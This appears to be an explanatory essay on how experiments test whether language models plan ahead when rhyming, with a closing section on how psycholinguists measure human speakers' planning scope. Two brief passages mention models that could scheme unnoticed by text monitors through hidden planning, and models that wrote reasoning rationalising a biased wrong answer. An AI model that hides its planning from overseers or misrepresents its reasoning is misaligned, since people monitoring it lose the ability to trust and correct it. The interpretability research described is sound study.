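# Do Language Models Aim at a Later Word or Keep Their Options Open? How Experiments Can Tell

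## What does it mean to say that a language model plans ahead?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers say a model plans ahead when something it computes early in a passage shapes what it writes later. They usually test this with rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

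The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense, and "rabbit" does both. Some internal equivalent of "rabbit" may have been present before the model wrote "His". Or the model may have written six words without regard to the rhyme and only then arrived at a word that fitted, which Lindsey and colleagues call improvisation. It may also have chosen words that left several rhymes possible ("habit" is another) and picked one late. The couplet would read the same in each case, so telling them apart means looking inside the model.

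### How a model produces a line

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a special character such as a line break. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. For the carrot couplet, this step always picked the most probable token. The process then repeats for the next token, so no single step produces a whole line.

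Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token's position, the network has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the latest position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers inside the network at any stage are its activations. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position, while attention layers move information between positions. Through attention, a position can draw on itself and earlier positions, but not on later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that attention is also the only path between positions inside the network.

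Suppose that at the line break after "grab it", the network computes activations that represent "rabbit". Attention can retrieve them when the model is about to write "like", and again before the last word. But the model can also attend to "grab it" itself and work out the rhyme when it needs one. It can also use other words it has already written, since "a starving" suggests a hungry creature whether or not the model prepared for one. An experiment on planning has to separate the effect of the stored activations from the effects of these other sources of information.

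### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Researchers could train a probe on the activations at the line break to predict the last word of the next line. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though counting by twos takes no planning.

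Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what an MLP layer does using a large set of units, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. These units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, which researchers identify from the texts that activate the feature most. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas were active in the computation that led to its answer, "Austin".

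Steering means changing activations during a run and observing the effect on the output. In the Dallas example, the researchers turned down the Texas features and turned up the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Steering also works without features. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines that rhyme on one sound, did the same for another sound, and took the difference. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one position in a new poem. After a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

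Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which part of the network carries an effect. Maar and colleagues used it on a poem whose first line ends in "brick". Gemma2 9B favoured "every trick" as the ending of the second line, but favoured "sun and rain" when steered towards "-ain". They then ran the model without steering and replaced only the activations of two attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) with their values from the steered run. This recovered 89% of the shift in preference. Both heads attend to the end of the first line, so the patch also shows where the rhyme information came from.

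### Forward and backward planning

Because a probe can find information that a model never uses, Hanna and Ameisen define planning by causes. Take an input of *n* tokens. The model plans if it has an internal representation of some token or concept *t* that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so that *t* is not simply the next token.
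- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning words that make *t* fit when it comes.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". If the model already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the model has planned forward. But a model can predict the word in between, "is", without representing the capital. There is backward planning only if the Austin representation also helps cause the "is". By contrast, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the article has to be "an" because the next word is "accountant". If a representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an", the model has planned backward, adjusting an earlier word to suit a later one.

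Maar and colleagues use the same two terms a little differently. They define forward planning as creating representations, at an earlier position, that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful when the representations help cause the goal token and the intermediate tokens make it more likely. The two definitions agree about causation but differ over what the model has to represent. A rhyme sound is a property of the last word, so a model that represents "-ight" in advance, but no particular word, plans ahead by Maar and colleagues' definition. It does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition unless we stretch "concept" to cover a sound. This difference matters for the carrot couplet because a model that represents only the sound of "grab it" has not yet chosen between "rabbit"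 and "habit".

Both definitions concern activations and leave out plans that a model writes down. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model first writes that it will end a line on "rabbit" and then composes the line, the plan is part of the text, so later positions can process it like any other words and a person can read it. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning and the hidden kind implicit. Hanna and Ameisen call the hidden kind latent, and study it partly because a model that plans without writing anything down could scheme unnoticed by anyone monitoring its text. The two kinds can occur together. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote out reasoning that rationalised it. The answer probably shaped the reasoning, which would make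 the written steps the product of a hidden plan.

### Why training on the next token might produce preparation

During training, a language model processes a real text, and at each position *i* it receives a loss Lᵢ, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the sum L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ by repeatedly computing its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, and taking a small step. Each term in the sum concerns only one token, so training seems at first not to reward preparation for later tokens.

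The terms are not independent, however, because later positions read the activations at position *i* through attention. A later loss Lⱼ therefore depends on what the network computed at *i*, and the gradient for that computation includes contributions from Lᵢ and every later Lⱼ. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the result "pre-caching" when the network computes something of no use for the present token because it will help with a later one. Their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps most with the present token also happens to be useful later, so later positions can use it without the network computing anything extra for them.

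"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests for pre-caching, in which a model computes something at one position because it will help at a later one. The paper compares ordinary models with "myopic" models, in which the gradient from a later loss cannot reach the activations at earlier positions. The first test was an artificial task whose answer sometimes required the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers, which is far easier if the network works out each sine as the number arrives. Ordinary models reached losses below 0.1, while myopic ones stayed near 1, not much better than the 1.26 that comes from always answering zero. On ordinary text the difference was slight. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. Most of the benefit of context therefore came from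 breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help with later ones. The gap between normal and myopic training did grow with model size, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin and colleagues add a source of preparation that Wu and colleagues did not analyse. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position will also run at others, even where it may have no immediate use. Rofin and colleagues split the gradient exactly into a direct part, a pre-cached part and a part due to this sharing. In very small models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2, though the models learned simple syntax just as well without it. The two increases are not quite comparable, because the models and data differ and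 because Rofin and colleagues' block also stops later losses from training some weights that Wu and colleagues let them train.

Pre-caching also differs from holding a future word. In the larger model Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues found that the features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less than others to a simple decoder of upcoming tokens. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But they tested general text, up to five tokens ahead, and the result could well be different for a couplet, where the first line tightly restricts the ending.

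Anticipating an ending can also improve a model's prediction of the very next token, apart from any effect on later losses. If a poet picked the rhyme first and built the line to reach it, the middle words depend on the last one, so a model that has guessed the last word will predict the middle words better. But this kind of training never rewards choosing words to make later ones easier to predict, because the text is already written and the model's predictions cannot change it.

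That fixed text also gives the model less to gain from preparing for later words. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself, a procedure called teacher forcing. When a model learns to predict "rabbit" from a finished poem, it already has "His hunger was like a starving" in front of it, and those words make "rabbit" much easier to predict. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how strong this effect can be, using a puzzle about a star-shaped graph. Several arms run out from a centre, and the model has to write down, node by node, the arm that leads to a given goal. Only the first step is hard. After that, teacher forcing supplies the previous correct node, and the model can look up which node it connects to. The paper calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do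 arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes gives it no training in how to find the goal, and the trained models chose the first step no better than chance. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal, which requires no looking ahead, learned the task.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens with stories, where an author must have the backstory in mind before writing the conflict it will resolve, but they did not test this. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes how far the failure extends. With small changes, such as hiding some of the correct earlier tokens during training, a standard model could learn the puzzle on small graphs, though the task became harder as the graphs grew. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How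 Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, confirmed that ordinary training stays at 50% on a graph with two arms, however much data the model gets. On a branching tree, where the previous node does not reveal the next, the same training began to work, and results improved with more data and larger models. So a model can still learn to look ahead under teacher forcing, but the training does not reward this wherever the revealed words make it unnecessary, and ordinary prose must contain many such places.

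Some current models are trained on more than next-token prediction. Huang and colleagues found that training a model to predict one extra token raised its accuracy on the two-armed graph from 50% to 100%, even though it still wrote one token at a time. Developers have used multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3. Most models also go through instruction tuning, further training that teaches them to follow requests. Maar and colleagues found that models generally scored higher on measures of planning after this tuning than before.

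## How does aiming at one word differ from keeping many endings possible?

*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming in language models, uses the example of a couplet that opens "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and closes "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The second line could also have ended in "light", "sight" or "flight". The acceptable set is all the words that would rhyme and make sense there. At the line break, before the model has written "and", any of five things could be true of the model.

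A model writing a rhyming line may have no lookahead, meaning that it computes nothing about the ending in advance and works out the rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

A model may represent a constraint that all the acceptable endings share. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In couplets on that sound, it tends to be active on the last word of the first line and on the line break that follows, but not on the line break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. Such a feature fits both "light" and "night", so it cannot by itself favour either. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break.

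The model may instead represent several weighted candidates, with "night" strong, "light" weaker and "flight" barely present. Or it may have a single target, "night", and choose words that lead to it. It may also use option-preserving hedging, which means choosing words that keep many acceptable endings possible without favouring one.

Hedging is a way of choosing words, whereas a constraint, a set of candidates and a target are things a model can represent. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) similarly distinguishes between information about possible futures, the computation that builds or updates it, and its effect on what the model does. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

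Several of these possibilities can be true of a model at once. A model that aims at "night" probably also represents the "-ight" sound, which it would have needed to find the word. A model that keeps several endings possible must represent either their shared sound or a list of candidates. If the candidates are weighted, this becomes closer to aiming at one word as one weight approaches 100%. A model cannot aim at "night" and stay neutral between "night" and "light" when choosing the same phrase, but it could begin the line with a phrase that leaves both words possible and settle on "night" halfway through. It could also have no lookahead at the line break and start looking ahead three words later.

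Representing several possible endings is different from choosing words that keep them possible. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) takes from control theory the idea that a good planner is "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several plausible futures under consideration and compares them before committing. The paper looks for this using puzzles in which two correct paths lead from a start to a goal and share no nodes in between. A model may well represent both paths before it answers, but the first intermediate node it writes rules out one of them, so no first step can keep both open. Rhyme is more useful here because some phrases leave several endings available.

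### Does hedging need foresight?

Keeping many endings possible may be no less sophisticated than aiming at one word. Classical AI has an example in the least-commitment planner, a program that leaves a decision open until something forces it. When planning how to paint a room, it records that buying paint and buying brushes must both come before painting, but does not decide which to buy first. To leave that order open safely, it has to represent the goal, know what each step requires and check that no step undoes another. It postpones the choice because looking ahead has shown that nothing yet depends on it. If the only brushes were in a shop that closes at noon, it would have to detect that and put that errand first.

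To keep many endings possible deliberately, a model would have to estimate how many good endings would remain after each phrase it might write. But a model can also write a phrase that allows many endings out of habit. For example, many nouns can follow "And could not bear the". A model may write this phrase because such phrases are common in English, and the rhyming words then remain available by chance.

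Sion describes a middle case between habit and calculation using reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward. A system can evaluate an action by working out its consequences, or by looking up a stored value based on how well such actions have turned out. In the middle case, it stores predictions of which situations tend to follow, so it can choose flexibly without simulating every path at each decision. A language model might have learned in this way that certain phrases rarely lead to trouble. Its choices would then reflect what tends to come later, even though it would not be considering "light" and "night" at the time.

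Changing the rhyme would help to show whether a model is tracking the set of acceptable endings or just has a habit of generic phrasing. Suppose the first line ended in "forgive". Most of its rhymes are verbs, such as "live", "give" and "relive", so "and could not bear to" leaves several possible endings, while "and could not bear the" leaves almost nothing but "sieve". A model that was tracking the acceptable endings would switch to "to", while one with the habit would keep writing "the".

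### Two scores for the next phrase

The difference between aiming and hedging can be put in numbers. Let *h* be the text so far, *x* a phrase the model might write next, and *y* the word that ends the line. Then p(y | h, x) is the probability that the line ends on *y* if the model writes *x*. A model aiming at a target *g* should prefer the phrase with the highest

p(g | h, x),

while a hedging model should prefer the phrase with the highest

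Σ p(y | h, x), summed over every *y* in the acceptable set.

In the example with the first line about fright, suppose the model can choose only between "and could not bear the", which is open, and "and fumbled for the", which is narrow because it strongly suggests "light". The probabilities below are invented.

| Phrase | light | night | sight | flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open: "and could not bear the" | .25 | .25 | .20 | .20 | .90 |
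| Narrow: "and fumbled for the" | .80 | .02 | .02 | .01 | .85 |

A hedger picks the open phrase, because .90 is more than .85. A planner aiming at "light" picks the narrow one, because .80 is more than .25. But a planner aiming at "night" also picks the open phrase, which gives .25 against .02, and so would planners aiming at "sight" or "flight". Seeing the model write "and could not bear the" therefore reveals very little about whether it is hedging or aiming at one word. The narrow phrase doesn't prove that the model was aiming at "light" either, since a model with no lookahead might write "fumbled" simply because a frightened person is likely to fumble. Sion makes the same point with a traveller at a junction, who may turn left after comparing two paths, in response to a familiar cue or by following a simple local rule.

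A very slight preference for one candidate word can make a model that appears to hedge appear to plan instead. Suppose a model holds all four words as candidates and scores each phrase by the weighted average of the four probabilities. With equal weights, the average is the hedging sum divided by four, so the model ranks every phrase exactly as a hedger does. If the weight on "light" rises from 25% to 27%, with the rest shared equally among the other three words, the narrow phrase ranks first.

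Another flaw of the hedging sum is that it measures how likely a phrase is to lead to some acceptable ending, not how many such endings remain possible. A phrase that gave "light" a probability of .97 and every other rhyme zero would score higher than both phrases in the table, though it leaves only one ending. To measure how many remain, one can rescale the four probabilities to add up to one and take the exponential of their entropy. This gives the number of equally likely endings that would be just as uncertain, which is about 4.0 for the open phrase and 1.3 for the narrow one. A test for hedging should report both the sum and this number.

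Hanna and Ameisen remark that it is harder to measure whether a context allows one particular word or many than to check whether steering changes the rhyme. Researchers could estimate p(y | h, x) by sampling many continuations of each phrase from the model. But if the model's hidden state already represents "night" as a target, it will raise the probability of "night" after either phrase, and the score will mix the effect of the words with the effect of the hidden state. The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case, because whether the article fits depends only on the first sound of the next word.

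### Why an ordinary predictor looks like a planner

Collecting thousands of lines and checking whether the early words suit the endings doesn't solve this problem. The early words will suit the endings even if the model never plans, because of an identity that holds for any probability distribution over whole texts.

Let *y* now range over every possible ending, acceptable or not. Each continuation that starts with *x* has exactly one ending, so the probability of *x* is the total over all the endings it could have:

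p(x | h) = Σ p(x, y | h), summed over *y*.

The product rule of probability splits each term in two:

p(x, y | h) = p(y | h) · p(x | h, y).

Putting these together gives

p(x | h) = Σ p(y | h) · p(x | h, y), summed over *y*.

The right-hand side looks like planning, where a model first draws an ending *y* with probability p(y | h) and then writes a phrase suited to it. A next-token predictor supplies the left-hand side. The two sides are equal whatever happens inside the model.

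In the example, suppose the model writes the open phrase 60% of the time and the narrow one, "fumbled for the", 40%. It then ends on "light" with probability .60 × .25 + .40 × .80 = .47. The narrow phrase accounts for .32 of that .47, so it appears in 68% of the lines ending in "light" but only 40% of lines overall. The model might have picked the ending and prepared for it, or picked the phrase first and then found a noun to fit. Both processes can produce exactly the same figures, so no amount of ordinary output can distinguish them, and an intervention is needed.

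Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that any distribution over complete sequences determines a set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa. They add up the probabilities of all the ways each partial sequence could continue, working back from the end. Dividing the total for a partial sequence by the total for the same sequence one token shorter gives the probability of its last token given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities together recovers the original distribution. An ideal next-token predictor therefore already takes every possible future into account. Blondel and colleagues conclude that the lookahead failures Bachmann and Nagarajan found in star-shaped puzzles come from the difficulty of reaching the best solution in training, not from the objective.

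They also explain why this is hard for a network. Its score for a token must combine the token's own value with the value of everything that could follow, and the network must compute the latter from the preceding text alone. Explicitly summing over all possible continuations takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Training on examples avoids this sum but leaves open how, and how well, a real network approximates the answer.

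The same mathematics suggests why a model might come to hedge. After pre-training, developers often train a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Blondel and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the model multiplies the original probability of each complete text by the exponential of its reward and rescales. Now suppose the reward is large for any line with an acceptable ending and zero otherwise. Adding up the continuations of each phrase shows that the new probability of *x* approaches

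p(x | h) × (hedging sum for *x*), rescaled.

The open phrase rises from 60% to about 61%, because .60 × .90 is .54, .40 × .85 is .34, and .54 is about 61% of their sum. If the reward went only to lines ending in "light", the multiplier would be the planner's score instead, and the open phrase would fall to 32%. Training that rewards any good rhyme therefore favours hedging, at least in the ideal case, while training that rewards one word favours aiming at it. The push towards hedging is tiny here because both phrases were already fairly safe. The result describes which words the ideal model would write, but not whether it represents any of the endings separately.

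A network could produce the right mixture of endings by fixing one ending and writing toward it, or by working out a distribution over all of them at every step. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that fixing one is easier. They use the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever writes the riddle has to find it first, because it connects shoes with spies. Their artificial version asks a model for two "children" followed by the "parent" they share. A model that settled on the parent first would need to learn only which children belong to which parent, whereas a model that goes straight from one child to the next has to learn which children go together. With *n* children per parent, that takes about *n* times as many examples. They argue that ordinary training pushes models into the method that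 needs more examples through a shortcut like the one in the star-shaped puzzles, since the parent can be inferred from the two children.

### What a single internal state can settle

An ordinary language model also lacks a source of randomness for picking one ending and then writing for it. Its activations at the line break depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, apart from small rounding differences between runs. Randomness enters afterwards, when a sampler chooses the next token. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) describes this step. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and looks up which token it falls on when the probabilities are laid end to end. If the model gives "and" .6, "her" .3 and "then" .1, a draw of .45 selects "and" and a draw of .75 selects "her". The network then receives the chosen token but not the number used to select it.

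Suppose researchers run the prompt about the carrot a hundred times with ordinary sampling, and 60 lines end on "rabbit" and 40 on "habit". The model's state at the line break was the same in every run, so it cannot have fixed either word as the ending. At most it made "rabbit" more likely. Any commitment to one word must have come later, as the model sampled the words of the line.

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) illustrates this with film reviews. A model trained on clearly positive and clearly negative reviews will write both kinds, but it makes no separate decision about which to write. Instead, it infers which kind it is writing from the words it has already produced. The paper gives a simplified version in which a hidden coin flip sets a bit, and each token copies that bit with a small chance of error. Suppose the error rate is 10%. A model that isn't given the bit assigns the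 first token a 50% chance of being 1. If the sampler picks 1, the chance that the next token is 1 rises to 82%, and after a second 1 it rises to 89%. The sampler has in effect flipped the coin, and the model now predicts almost as if it had been given the result from the start.

A model can still commit to an ending very early. Once the sampler has chosen "His", the model computes a new state, which may keep "rabbit" as the target from then on. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for such moments in the older model GPT-3.5 by tracking how the likely outcomes changed with each new token. It found evidence of "forking tokens", where choosing one probable word over another leads to a different result. A fork shows when the outcome changed, but not whether the model then formed a target or the words so far just suited a different ending.

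A model might hold "rabbit" as a target and still miss it occasionally, when the sampler picks an odd word after which "rabbit" no longer fits. Such misses could explain a 97 to 3 split between endings, but a 60 to 40 split is hard to explain this way. Getting the same ending every time doesn't prove that the model held a target either, because the prompt may make "rabbit" so natural that a model improvising the line would always end there. And if the model always takes its most probable token, as it did in the published carrot couplet, the prompt determines the whole line, so the ending is fixed at the line break even if the model has no representation of it there.

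Nagarajan and colleagues trained models with a meaningless random string before each example, then gave them new strings. The models produced varied outputs even when they always took the most probable token. One possible explanation, which they call speculative, is that the string lets the model pursue one idea from the start instead of maintaining several. A written chain of thought could have the same effect, since the sampler has already made many choices before the poem begins. Researchers therefore have to hold everything before the line break exactly fixed to apply the determinism argument.

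Fleuret went further and built the random draw into the network, halfway up its layers. The training texts were rows of 64 underscores in which one letter appeared eight times in a row at a random position, with some stray exclamation marks. When training allowed the draw to carry enough information, it came to determine where the letters would go. The letters appeared in nearly the same place across samples only when those samples shared a draw, as we would expect if the position were decided before writing. A standard model could imitate this agreement only by always making the same decision for the same prompt.

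### What each possibility predicts

Resampling from the line break is therefore a useful first test, but several of the five possibilities allow varied endings. Two interventions help separate them. One is suppression, in which researchers turn down the representation of one ending and see what the model writes. In the carrot couplet, suppressing the features for "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a powerful habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites this result as a sign that those features had a causal effect. The switch fits a model with two weighted candidates, but a model with only one target might also produce "habit" by choosing a new ending after the suppression. To tell these apart, researchers need to check whether "habit" was already represented before the suppression.

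The other intervention, activation patching, replaces the model's state at one position and layer with the state from another run. *Where's the Plan?* calls that position and layer a causally active planning site if a state from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. If a site passes this test, the model has some lookahead at that point, but it may not have chosen a word, because a constraint shared by many rhyming words would redirect the rhyme just as well. To distinguish a chosen word from a shared constraint, experimenters can check which of the new rhymes appear and whether the words between the patched position and the rhyme change to suit one of them or many.

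The table gives the predictions for each possibility in its pure form, assuming that researchers intervene only at the line break and that the model can still read the first line.

| At the line break, the model has | Resampling the second line | Suppressing the most frequent ending | Replacing the state with one from another rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | Endings follow from whichever words the sampler picks | No effect, as there is nothing to suppress | No effect; the model takes the rhyme from the first line |
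| A shared constraint | Various words with the same sound | No single word to suppress; suppressing the sound weakens all the rhymes | Various words with the new sound; the middle words favour none of them |
| Several weighted candidates | Several endings, the strongest candidate most often | The other candidates become more frequent, and the middle words shift to suit them | The other run's candidates, in roughly its proportions |
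| One held target | Nearly always the same ending, by different routes | The model has to find a new ending, and the middle words stop preparing for the old one | The other run's target, with middle words that prepare for it |
| Active preservation of options | Several endings, after phrases that suit many of them | Little change in the middle words, which already suit the other endings | Various words with the new sound, after phrases that suit many of them |

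## How do psycholinguists measure how far ahead speakers plan?

The same question arises with human speakers. Someone who says "The dog and the foot move above the kite" may have had "kite" ready before saying "The", or may have come up with it mid-sentence, and the sentence sounds the same either way. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, use the term "planning scope" for how much of an utterance a speaker prepares before starting to speak. They infer it from slips of the tongue, delays, eye movements and electrical signals from the brain, because they cannot replace part of a speaker's mental state the way activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state.

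Speakers must prepare some words while saying others, which researchers call incremental production. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope*, a study of sentence production, puts the average time to encode one word and prepare its first syllable at 600 milliseconds (ms). Dutch speakers in conversation produce 4.23 syllables a second, so a two-syllable word lasts about 470 ms. A speaker who began preparing each word only after finishing the last would fall silent for over half a second between words. Researchers disagree about how much speakers must prepare before they start talking.

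### Three levels, each with its own scope

Most theories divide speaking into three levels. At the first, the speaker forms a message, an idea not yet in words, such as the idea that a thief is stealing a painting. At the second, the speaker chooses words and grammar, for instance making the noun "thief" the subject of the verb "steal". A word at this level is an abstract entry called a lemma, which has a meaning and a grammatical category but no sounds. At the third, the speaker retrieves the sounds and prepares the movements that produce them.

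Speakers can plan further ahead at some levels than at others. A speaker might have the whole theft in mind but have chosen only the nouns in the first phrase and prepared the sounds of only "the thief". In *Scope of Message Planning*, Konopka (2025) contrasts two views of planning at the first level, the message. In linear incrementality, the speaker thinks of the thief and finds the word, then thinks of the stealing and finds that word, and so on. In hierarchical incrementality, the speaker grasps who did what to whom before starting to put it into words.

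Evidence that a speaker anticipated the painting therefore does not show that the speaker had chosen the word "painting". Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) observe that studies of planning scope typically leave it unclear which level of planning they measure. People grasp the gist of a simple picture within a few hundred milliseconds, so they may have the whole message in mind before they speak, even if they work out the wording piece by piece.

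### Slips of the tongue

The idea that speakers plan further ahead at some levels than at others owes much to Merrill Garrett, who compared two kinds of speech error in the 1970s. In a word exchange, two words trade places, as in "She left the car in her keys" for "She left the keys in her car". In a sound exchange, two sounds trade places, as in "a lig boaf" for "a big loaf". Word exchanges often cross from one phrase to another, while sound exchanges mostly involve words close together.

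Two items can swap only if both are available when the speaker places the first. In the example, the speaker must already have chosen "car" when they reach the position meant for "keys". In Garrett's model, speakers therefore plan abstract words further ahead than sounds, as *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* describes.

But errors are weak evidence about ordinary speech. They are rare, they come from moments when production went wrong, and collectors probably notice some kinds more readily than others. They are also little help in working out timing. An exchange late in a sentence shows that two words were active together at that point, but either could have become active after the speaker began the sentence.

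Roelofs (1998), in *Rightward incrementality in encoding simple phrasal forms in speech production*, used a controlled experiment to study how speakers plan sounds. Some Dutch verbs include a particle that can come before or after the main part of the verb. For example, "look up" is "opzoeken" as an infinitive but "zoek op" as a command. On each trial, participants produced one of three such utterances as fast as they could. When the particle came first, they were faster if all three utterances shared the particle, but not if they shared the verb. When the verb came first, the pattern reversed. Knowing the later part in advance did not help, as expected if speakers prepare the sounds of an utterance from beginning to end.

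### The delay before speech

The most common measure of planning scope is onset latency, the time between a picture appearing and the speaker starting to describe it. If making a later part of the description harder delays the start, the speaker was presumably planning that part before speaking.

Smith and Wheeldon (1999) used this logic with moving pictures. Participants said either "The dog and the foot move above the kite" or "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". Both sentences name the same three objects in the same order, but the first opens with a longer phrase, and speakers took longer to start it. Smith and Wheeldon concluded that speakers prepare the words of the first phrase before they begin, but not those of the whole sentence.

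The delay has at least two other possible explanations. First, the dog and the foot form a visual group when they move together, and a display that opens with a group may take longer to process than one with a single moving dog. Second, speakers might always prepare the first two content words, whatever the phrase. Those are "dog" and "foot" in one sentence but "dog" and "moves" in the other, and "moves" is easy to retrieve because it comes up repeatedly.

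Martin, Crowther and colleagues answered both objections in *Planning in Sentence Production* (2010). In two experiments, they made the second content word equally easy to retrieve in both kinds of sentence. In two more, they used stationary pictures and asked participants either to describe a display in a sentence or to list its objects. A delay caused by the display alone should affect lists as well as sentences. Sentences with a longer first phrase still started later in all four experiments, and Martin and colleagues concluded that speakers plan a phrase at a time by default.

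Researchers can also remove the visual difference by keeping the display the same and changing the grammar. In *Scope of Lexical Access in Spoken Sentence Production*, Allum and Wheeldon showed Japanese speakers one of two pictured objects in advance. If speakers retrieve an object's name before they start, an early look at the object should let them start sooner. A preview of either object helped when the sentence opened with a phrase joining the two nouns, but only a preview of the first object helped when the sentence called for a listing structure. Because the displays were the same in both cases, visual grouping cannot explain the difference.

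Neither result separates the levels, because an early look at a flower gives the speaker both the idea of a flower and time to find its name. Onset latency doesn't separate them either, since it includes all the preparation that delays speech. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* (Zhao and Yang, 2016) describes an earlier experiment that separated some of this preparation. Speakers normally start "The dog and the flower are both red" later than "The dog above the flower is red". Participants saw both objects before a colour cue told them which sentence to use, so they could retrieve the names in advance but not settle the grammar. The difference disappeared, so it must have come from preparing ideas or words, but the experiment did not show which.

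The total time between picture and speech can also hide a change in one of its parts. Ots (2021), in *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation*, notes that message planning seems to take up only about 30% of that time, so an effect on message planning may be hard to detect in the total. Researchers still compare these totals. For example, Prystauka, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Predicted Brain Age for Explaining Variability*, had people aged 60 and over produce phrases such as "The cone and the grape" and "The cone above the grape".

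### Interfering with one word at a time

Researchers can test whether a speaker has begun to select a particular word by trying to disrupt that word alone. In picture-word interference, the participant describes a picture while hearing or seeing an irrelevant word, the distractor. A person naming a picture of a cat takes longer if the distractor is "dog" than if it is "door". The usual explanation is that words related in meaning compete for selection. A distractor that sounds like the intended word instead affects how the speaker retrieves that word's sounds.

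Meyer (1996) applied this method to utterances such as "The dog is next to the flower". Speakers started later when the distractor was related in meaning to either noun, but a distractor related in sound changed the starting time only when it resembled the first noun. Meyer took this to mean that speakers had selected both words before starting but had retrieved the sounds of only the first. This agrees with the speech errors Garrett analyzed, and the evidence comes from fluent speech with a known starting point.

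But researchers may be wrong about where the interference from a related word arises, since "dog" could disturb the idea of a cat as well as the choice of the word "cat". The result has also been hard to reproduce. In a similar, earlier experiment with two-noun sentences, Zhao and Yang found that words related in meaning interfered only with the first noun.

Their 2016 study therefore used another way of making words hard to select. People name pictures more slowly when all the items in a block are, say, fruits than when the items come from several categories. Zhao and Yang had Chinese speakers describe pairs of pictures in two kinds of sentence, one that joined the nouns ("The chair and the boat are both red") and one that said the first object was above the second. In one experiment they varied whether the first nouns in a block shared a category, and in the other they varied whether the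 second nouns did. They also added brain recordings, using electrodes on the scalp to measure event-related potentials, which are average changes in voltage after the pictures appear.

A shared category affected both the latencies and the voltages when it involved the first noun, but had no effect on either when it involved the second. Each block used one sentence structure and repeated the same six pictures, which should have made it easier to prepare more in advance. Zhao and Yang concluded that speakers select words one at a time.

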